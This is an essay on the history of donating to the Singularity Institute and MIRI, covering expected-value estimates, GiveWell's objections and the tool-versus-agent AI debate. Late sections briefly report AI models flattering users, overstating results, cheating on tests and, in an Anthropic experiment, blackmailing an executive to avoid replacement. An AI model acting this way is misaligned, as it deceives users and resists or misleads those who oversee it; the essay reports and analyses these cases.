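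The outsider decided to donate. The filings had shown that the Institute was careful with money, but they could not show whether its research made anyone safer. The writer asked how donors would ever verify that.

Money was still tight at the end of 2011, when Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, reminded supporters that the Institute was seeking another $100,000. The sums are now much larger. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from a December appeal that had aimed for $6 million, then $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Nearly half of the December money was a match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. Evans, who gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004, was still on the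 list of donors.

### Lives per dollar

By 2010 the Institute described itself as a choice for people interested in "optimal philanthropy", which meant getting the largest expected benefit from each dollar. To compare it with other charities, a donor would multiply the number of lives at stake by how much a dollar changes the probability of saving them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 million donation lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each. Nobody has measured the actual reduction in risk, and the expected number of lives saved is proportional to it.

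| Fall in risk bought by $1 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 8 million | 12.5 cents |
| One in a million | 8,000 | $125 |
| One in a billion | 8 | $125,000 |

In 2009 GiveWell thought VillageReach, a charity that helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique, would save lives for less than $1,000 each. The gift in the top row is thousands of times better than that, and the gift in the bottom row is more than a hundred times worse. An informed and honest person could have defended any of the three rows.

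Salamon made an actual estimate of this kind at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to a mocking account of the talk in The New Atlantis (2009), she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives at about 7 billion. She concluded that $100 would save something like 800 lives, or eight per dollar, and that half a day of somebody's time would save about as many. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also used the figure, calling it very crude, to answer a LessWrong user who asked what another $1,000 would do. He had given six times as much to research on ageing as to the Institute. Salamon told him the money would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's work on papers that the staff had no time to write.

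At eight lives per dollar, that month saves 8,000 people. A 7% risk to 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives, so if every dollar saved eight, about $61 million would remove the danger completely. Salamon was estimating the value of the next dollar in 2009, when hardly anyone worked on the problem, and could fairly reply that later dollars would do less, though they would have to do much less. MIRI alone took in about $16 million between December 2025 and early 2026, enough at eight lives per dollar to remove about a quarter of the risk, and nobody there thinks it has done that.

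Taken seriously, the calculation also justified giving away everything, despite the hardship this could cause the donor. One donor gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, in December 2010, and another whole balance, $5,100, the next summer. This donor had other savings and a secure job, but commenters went on to discuss someone with a reliable job and nothing else to fall back on. If a person has a 3% chance of losing their job within the year, giving everything away has a positive expected value unless the resulting hardship would be more than about 33 times as bad as the gift is good. Someone who believes that each dollar saves eight lives would never judge the hardship to be that bad. The sensible answer in the thread was to build up an emergency fund and give the money a year later, since the Institute would eventually receive nearly as much and the donor would run far less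 risk.

### What else the money could do

Some doubters accepted the danger but not the Institute's way of dealing with it. In the summer of 2011, a commenter who hoped to become an AI researcher compared two ways to reduce the risk of disaster. He gave the Institute's research a 0.1% chance of succeeding in time, in which case he thought it would cut the risk by 90%. The alternative was to promote careful statistical methods and concern for safety within ordinary AI research. He gave this a 30% chance of success and thought it would cut the risk by 10%.

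- The Institute's approach lowers P by 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%.
- Work within the field lowers P by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

On these guesses, work within the field does 33 times as much good. Another commenter pointed out that the Institute could also fund such work by supporting researchers elsewhere. The guesses were no better supported than Salamon's, but they show that a donor could accept everything the Institute said about the stakes and still give the money to somebody else.

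### Whether an outsider could check

By June 2010 several people had asked GiveWell about the value of a gift to the Institute, according to GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky later published his objections at length. That August a LessWrong user called XiXiDu, who was himself a donor, put the outsider's difficulty in a post that drew more than 600 comments, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*

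XiXiDu could follow many of the individual arguments but could not tell whether the case as a whole had any foundation. No independent experts had reviewed it. Well-informed people such as Vinge and Kurzweil did not seem nearly as alarmed as Yudkowsky. XiXiDu wrote that if someone made coherent arguments that a new particle collider was going to destroy the universe, he would want to hear from physicists unconnected with that person.

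Yudkowsky told him to read more, starting with the debate with Hanson. He said that scientists had no reason to review very long arguments, because they would gain no prestige from doing so. He added that suspending judgement was not a realistic policy, because a donor who feels unable to judge still has to decide whether to give. He said such a donor should multiply the value of the work by the chance that the claims are true.

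He was right that keeping the money is also a decision. But his answer left the donor to read material written mostly by the person asking to be believed, and then to estimate a probability that the donor had just said he could not estimate. Another commenter asked whether each step in the reasoning was certain enough for the conclusion to hold. Six steps that are each 80% likely have only a 26% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky thought that several separate arguments led to an intelligence explosion, so the conclusion did not depend on any one of them. Three independent arguments, each with a 26% chance of being sound, give a 59% chance that at least one is.

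For a donor, the difference between 26% and 59% is small, because it only roughly doubles the cost of saving a life, while the guess about what a dollar achieves can change that cost a thousandfold. Outside review of the theory could therefore settle only the less important part of the donor's uncertainty. The Institute did get some outside review. Its 2011 appeal mentioned that it had helped Chalmers with his paper on the singularity and that an entire journal issue would respond to him. But Chalmers examined whether an intelligence explosion would happen and did not address whether giving the Institute $1,000 would make one safer.

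### Pascal's wager

Supporters of the Singularity Institute argued that if a $500 gift raised the Institute's chance of saving everyone by one in 7 billion, the gift would be as good as saving one life for certain. A critic on LessWrong replied that the same $500 might just as easily make a disaster more likely. The critic thought the Institute's reasoning failed in the same way as Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because the reward for being right is infinite. One objection to the wager is that some other god might punish people for that belief, and nobody can say that this is less likely.

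He compared the donor to someone who concentrates on "heads" while a coin is in the air. Thoughts are physical events, so the effort must have some tiny effect on the coin, but nobody could know whether it makes heads more likely. He said the honest estimate of an effect is zero when the only reason to expect one is that everything affects everything else.

One defender replied that effort usually tends towards its target: a person driving to a grocery store is more likely to arrive there than at any other place picked at random. Another commenter objected that nobody had ever seen this store, and that some of the people looking for it thought the Institute was going the wrong way. A second defender argued that work with two chances in a million of helping and one in a million of doing harm is still worth a net one in a million. The arithmetic is correct, but the critic's complaint was that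 nobody could know the ratio was two to one.

The better reply was that the probabilities were not tiny. Eight lives per dollar means about one chance in a billion that a given dollar prevents extinction. A commenter in 2011 calculated from this that doubling the Institute's budget for a year would have about one chance in 2,000 of preventing extinction, which did not seem obviously crazy to him. A single dollar, like a single vote, has a minute chance of mattering because many others go towards the same result. Even the most persistent sceptic in that discussion thought that research with unlimited funds might reduce the total risk by about 1%. One percent of 7 billion people is 70 million, so if "unlimited" meant $10 billion, that would be about $143 a life.

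So the comparison with Pascal fails for anyone who accepts numbers of roughly this size. It applies only to supporters who said that the calculation would favor donating however small the chance was. But the fact that one in 2,000 is larger than one in a billion isn't evidence that it is the right probability. The commenter derived it from Salamon's estimate and then judged that it sounded reasonable.

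The critic's point about harm does not depend on tiny numbers. Suppose the same $1 million gift changes the risk by one in a million, but could either lower or raise it. If the chance that it helps is 75%, it saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $250 each. At 50% it saves nobody, and at 45% it causes 800 deaths in expectation. To do better than a charity that saves a life for $1,000, the donor has to be more than 56% sure that the work helps. Good noticed in 1965 that the value of his machine could be positive or negative, and here the same uncertainty applies to work meant to make the machine safe.

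The work might do harm, because the Institute wanted to attract talented and wealthy people to the subject of advanced AI, and some of them might decide to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were then starting DeepMind, went to the Singularity Summit in 2010 partly to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn invested as well. A donor could count the introduction as a success because DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI more than most people in the field, or as a heavy loss if they think DeepMind's progress set off the race between AI companies. Either way, the introduction may have affected the world more than any paper the Institute had published by then.

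## GiveWell's objections and the Singularity Institute's replies

In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, gave an initial opinion of the Institute on the GiveWell blog. He believed AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think the Institute offered donors a strong opportunity to do good.

Karnofsky complained in the comments that most arguments for charities of this kind would sound equally good regardless of the facts about the particular project and its staff. The argument that extinction would be terrible, for example, supports every group that claims to prevent it, including ineffective ones. He did not object to small probabilities in themselves, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, suggested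 that a donor who could not name a probability might still be confident that it was above some low threshold. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

### What the Institute would do with more money

In the February 2011 interview about the Institute's costs, Jasen Murray and others told Karnofsky that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, $250,000 of it from Peter Thiel, and was spending about $500,000 a year. When he asked whether substantially more money would let them do more, they said they had no immediate plans for it, but might improve their living and working quarters or pay for a panel of scientists to sort out confusing subjects such as nutrition. They said a team to build a Friendly AI could eventually cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork.

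Karnofsky concluded that the Institute was not yet asking for new donors. The remaining question was whether its existing donors should keep giving ("hold") or stop ("sell"). By January 2012 its representatives had told him that they could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

He also wanted some outside proof of ability, such as patents, publications or a commercial product in a harmless field like speech recognition or translation. The Institute answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AI might help someone build an unfriendly AI. This made it hard for donors to tell whether the Institute was holding back good work or had none. But the Institute's worry was reasonable, because in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's leading models, for machine translation.

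### Pulling a large estimate toward a prior

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes made the Institute a good bet even if its chance of success was tiny. His fullest answer, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), begins with an example about restaurants. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging five, because three reviews are weak evidence compared with what they already know about restaurants. A rough estimate of a charity's value is also weak evidence, so a donor should combine it with a *prior*, meaning what the donor would have expected before seeing the estimate.

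Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean zero and variance P, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If an estimate x has an error with variance E, the adjusted value is

x × P / (P + E).

With P = 1, an estimate of 10 becomes 5 if E is 1, but only about 0.1 if E is 100. For extravagant claims, Karnofsky assumed that the error is as large as the claim, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. If x is 1,000, E is then 1,000,000, and the adjusted value is

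1,000 × 1 / (1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001.

A claim of 1,000 therefore counts for a hundredth as much as a claim of 10. Someone who cautiously multiplies the 1,000 by 1% still gets 10, which is ten thousand times what this formula gives.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the error stays at E = 100 however large the claim is, an estimate of 1,000 is adjusted to about 10, and bigger claims always count for more. If P is 1,000,000, because the donor thinks that actions differ enormously in value, an estimate of 1,000 with an error just as large is adjusted to 500. Under a bell curve with P = 1, an action worth 1,000 is practically impossible before anyone has looked at it. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like this.

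Karnofsky noted that the same method works on logarithms, which suit charities better because they compare options by ratio. For example, if Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, then E = 9 in powers of ten. The table gives the adjusted cost of saving a life, taking the middle of the resulting range, for several priors invented for illustration.

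| Spread among charities (one standard deviation) | Typical charity saves a life for $1,000 | Typical charity saves a life for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of about 3 (P = 0.25) | $780 | $69,000 |
| A factor of 10 (P = 1) | $410 | $26,000 |
| A factor of 1,000 (P = 9) | $11 | $110 |

The unadjusted figure is 12.5 cents, so every prior raises the cost greatly. But a donor whose alternative saves a life for $1,000 would still choose the Institute in four of the six cases. The adjustment refutes the claim that any chance of success is enough, but it shows that the Institute was a bad choice only if the donor already believes that most charities achieve little and that few do far better than the rest. Karnofsky believed roughly this, since he had usually found more unwarranted optimism the longer he examined an estimate. Logarithms also leave out harm, as Ord pointed out about health programmes,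 and work on AI might well do harm.

Amodei doubted that the formula was very useful for exact calculation. He compared making decisions by explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He did not expect ever to have to choose in practice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that reduced poverty, because he thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were still too distant and poorly understood to act on.

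### A safety theory that nobody could test

In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. GiveWell as a whole endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but the arguments were his own. He had long assumed that his doubts were a layman's misunderstandings, but after many conversations with supporters and critics, he decided that nobody had answered them.

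Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its goals were safe, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. Even then, he put the chance of a disaster at more than 90%, because the argument might use the wrong definition of safety, the programmers might choose values with terrible consequences that nobody had foreseen, or the machine might misunderstand the world in a way that became clear only after it had changed the world a great deal. He thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them along the way.

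In his official answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the Institute's executive director agreed that the problem was very hard and described more ways to fail. For example, the machine's values might change when it revised its concepts, or its builders might prefer an AI that made them kings. But Muehlhauser thought that not trying would be worse, so Karnofsky's argument was convincing only if there was a safer kind of AI to build instead.

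In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012), Yudkowsky disputed the 90% figure, asking how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. He also said that the proof he had in mind would show that a machine keeps its goals when it rewrites itself. It would not guarantee safety, and most of the work would be in choosing the right goals.

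Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. But Yudkowsky conceded a good deal in his reply, writing that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. Karnofsky was worried because humanity might get only one guess.

Nobody has run the experiment, and developers now train their systems instead of writing out the goals, so there is no formal specification for 100 experts to check. Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic than the critic he was answering, though partly for different reasons.

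### Tool AI

Karnofsky's most original proposal first appeared in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He pictured a general AI that worked like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it, then leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Predict the results of the possible actions.
3. Score each action by how well its results match what the user wants.
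4. Display the best action and its likely consequences.

An *agent* would carry out the best action at step 4, while a *tool* would only display it, leaving the user to ask questions, change the request or ignore the answer. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no motive to deceive anyone, because its instructions did not include bringing about a result. He expected general AI to work this way because almost all software seemed to him to do so. He complained that the Institute had hardly discussed the idea and was encouraging people to build agents, which he considered more dangerous. A tool might also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory obsolete.

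Tallinn objected that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program, which would keep asking for the best next step and carrying it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy. But he expected people with good intentions to wait until they were very confident it was safe, and thought reckless people would ignore a theory of friendliness anyway. Tallinn replied that Karnofsky's argument held only if the first general AI was a tool, it had no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to make an agent. He put the chance of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%.

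Yudkowsky saw dangers in the tool itself, before anyone connected it to anything.

- **The search.** No program can score every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, finding a method that solves any position in 20 moves took years of original mathematics and programming. A tool able to solve harder problems would have to do research and write programs of its own, so a great deal would happen before it displayed anything.
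- **The explanation.** If the tool proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check that the sequence made the right protein. They would have to take the answer on trust.
- **The scoring.** Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers, accurately, that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing. If the tool instead scores its answers by how well things turn out for the user, it may do best by telling people something false.

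He concluded that a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent. He also rejected Karnofsky's description of ordinary software, since cars adjust the fuel mix without their drivers' approval and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. To account for the Institute's silence on tool AI, he listed more than a dozen well-known researchers and writers who had thought about the problem without seeing tool AI as the obvious solution. He allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent and might turn out to be the best choice.

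Karnofsky answered with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. If someone found a practical approximation, it could print its plan instead of acting. People would examine the plan, change the program until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals concern only the signals it receives, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. Printing its plans in a form that people could understand was another unsolved problem. This is a good criticism of AIXI, but it does not refute Karnofsky's main point, that people learn more by testing a working system than by theorising before they have one.

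A systems administrator made a shrewd forecast in the comments on Karnofsky's post by describing their own usual practice. They would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

AI companies have since built what is essentially Tallinn's master program. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, at first only answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected. Developers then connected such models to other software. A simple program runs the command that the model suggests, sends back the result and requests the next command, until the model signals that it has finished. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on its user's behalf, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs. Claude Code normally requests permission before a risky step, but users can turn these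 requests off with a setting labelled as dangerous. By 2026 companies were using such agents to help train new models.

Karnofsky was wrong that developers would wait until they were very confident. Waiting for a person to approve each step is slow, and a company whose product does the whole job has an advantage over one whose product only gives advice.

Models that only give answers have caused trouble too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said this was partly because it had used their thumbs-up ratings in training. This was a mild form of the scoring problem, since the training rewarded answers that people liked, though nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. The two models that overstated their results in Epoch AI's test would also have misled anyone who relied on their reports.

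Some evidence also supports Karnofsky. In a June 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models from several companies controlled a fictional firm's email, and some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But a model that could only display text to a careful user could not have sent the emails. Karnofsky was also right that capable systems would arrive early enough for people to experiment on them, and safety researchers now use models to test other models.

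### Too many things had to be true

Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario required a sudden jump to a general AI whose builders would need a theory of friendliness. He expected specialised programs to come first. These might change the world beyond recognition, or help people study the problem so well that earlier work became useless. He told Tallinn that some of the Institute's research seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. He also thought friendliness might come without special effort, since programmers tend to judge a program's intelligence by whether its answers are helpful. He was over 90% confident that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

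Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who took part in the call, answered that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

In his reply, Muehlhauser set out an argument that does not need an intelligence explosion.

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks.
2. They will not necessarily do what people want.
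3. People can do things that make a good outcome more likely.
4. They should start now, because the work may take a long time and the change may be quick.

The change could be quick even if no machine improves itself, because people with enough computers could turn one AI into ten billion by copying it. Muehlhauser added that the Institute wanted to employ experts who could judge which research would remain useful, so it was not betting on one theory.

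This is a much better argument than the one Karnofsky had criticised. If each step is 80% likely given the previous ones, the whole argument has a 41% chance of being right, which is ample reason to work on the problem. But it supports funding any competent AI safety group, and gives no particular reason to choose the Institute, whose main research was on the mathematics of programs that rewrite themselves.

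Karnofsky turned out to be largely right about that research but wrong about the broader question. Nobody had anticipated the current models in any detail, and their developers made little use of the Institute's mathematics. But the models are general, and the leading companies employ large teams to study whether a model's goals match what people want. Making a model cleverer does not ensure that they match, because a model that could do a programming task properly sometimes cheats on the test instead.

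### The Institute's record

Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the organisation, and Muehlhauser conceded much of this part of the critique. A LessWrong user reposted that part separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| After years of writing, the Institute had no clear answer to basic objections. | Its arguments were often vague. Writing them up clearly took money and people, and it had started to do so. |
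| Few impressive people endorsed its specific views. | This was generally true. The Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. |
| It avoided tests of its ability, such as making a commercial product. | Products would distract from the mission, but the Institute should test itself wherever it could. |
| Its staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. | They had often overestimated their rationality, and its leaders had often run the organisation irrationally. |
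| They spent most of their time on things other than AI or safety theory. | The Institute first had to attract supporters, because a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. |
| The 2009 theft took 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. | Two former employees took the money. The Institute had won judgments for the full amount and recovered several thousand dollars. |

Karnofsky blamed the theft on poor hiring or poor financial controls. Muehlhauser said that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

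The two men disagreed most about rationality. Karnofsky thought success, such as a profitable company or a major prize, was the best evidence of it. Muehlhauser answered that psychologists had found rationality to be only a weak predictor of success, and that inheriting a billion dollars was a better one. He was right about the research as he described it, but donors have to judge by results because they cannot observe how well a stranger reasons.

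Muehlhauser had joined the Institute as a researcher in September 2011, with no management experience, and later became its director. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he said he had solved most problems by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved them before, and following their advice. When he called the Institute's official advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He wrote that the Institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky admitted he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organisation. He credited donors with keeping it going until it found someone who could.

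A donor could take this as a reason for or against giving, since earlier donations had paid for years of bad management but had also kept the Institute running long enough to improve. Muehlhauser thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it because it already had supporters, staff and experience. He said it should close, though, if a more effective and equally flexible group appeared.

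Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds a gift until the donor recommends a charity. He did not think a charity was entitled to support just because it was the only group working on a problem, and he hoped withholding money would push the Institute to improve. But the Institute had begun many of its reforms before he published, while donations were still coming in.

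### A change of mind and four grants

The Institute narrowed its work over the following year. It sold the Singularity Summit, left the teaching of rationality to a separate organisation and became MIRI. Karnofsky questioned its staff again in October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). By then MIRI was running research workshops, and Yudkowsky was preparing to write up the open problems in Friendly AI. These changes partly answered the complaint that the organisation's activities had little to do with its goals.

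GiveWell's programme for giving outside its usual causes had meanwhile grown into the Open Philanthropy Project, which Karnofsky led. In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had originally guessed that AI researchers had good reasons for their lack of concern, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents, and had not bothered to explain them. He changed his mind as he got to know the researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

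Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011 that he could be persuaded by either a direct argument or a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. The second condition was reasonable for an outsider, but it led him to treat the experts' silence as evidence when many of them had never examined the question. The longer document behind the announcement, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, shows that he had also reconsidered how much metrics and feedback loops should matter in choosing what to fund. He had criticised the Institute for lacking both.

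But he had changed his mind only about the danger, not about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while stating strong reservations. Its advisers and the outside academics it consulted thought the research had made limited progress and doubted that it would do much to reduce the risk. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because they might be wrong, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem early. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, after a machine-learning researcher strongly praised a MIRI paper on how a program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. It gave about $2.7 million more in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years.

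The first grant can be reconciled with what Karnofsky wrote in 2011, even though the evidence that MIRI's research would help was still weak. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a funder expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve an enormous amount. In the formula, this means a large P, so a rough but very high estimate is discounted less. A foundation making many such grants can also tolerate being wrong about most of them, unlike a donor who gives everything to one charity.

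The cause, at least, later gained more endorsements. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes AI safety's growth from the hobby of a few "weird transhumanists" into a respectable field, with teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. In 2012 Karnofsky had expected ordinary caution to keep most developers from releasing an unsafe agent. He left Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in April 2024, according to the foundation. He works at Anthropic, where he focuses on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The policy sets out the precautions the company must take as its models become more capable.
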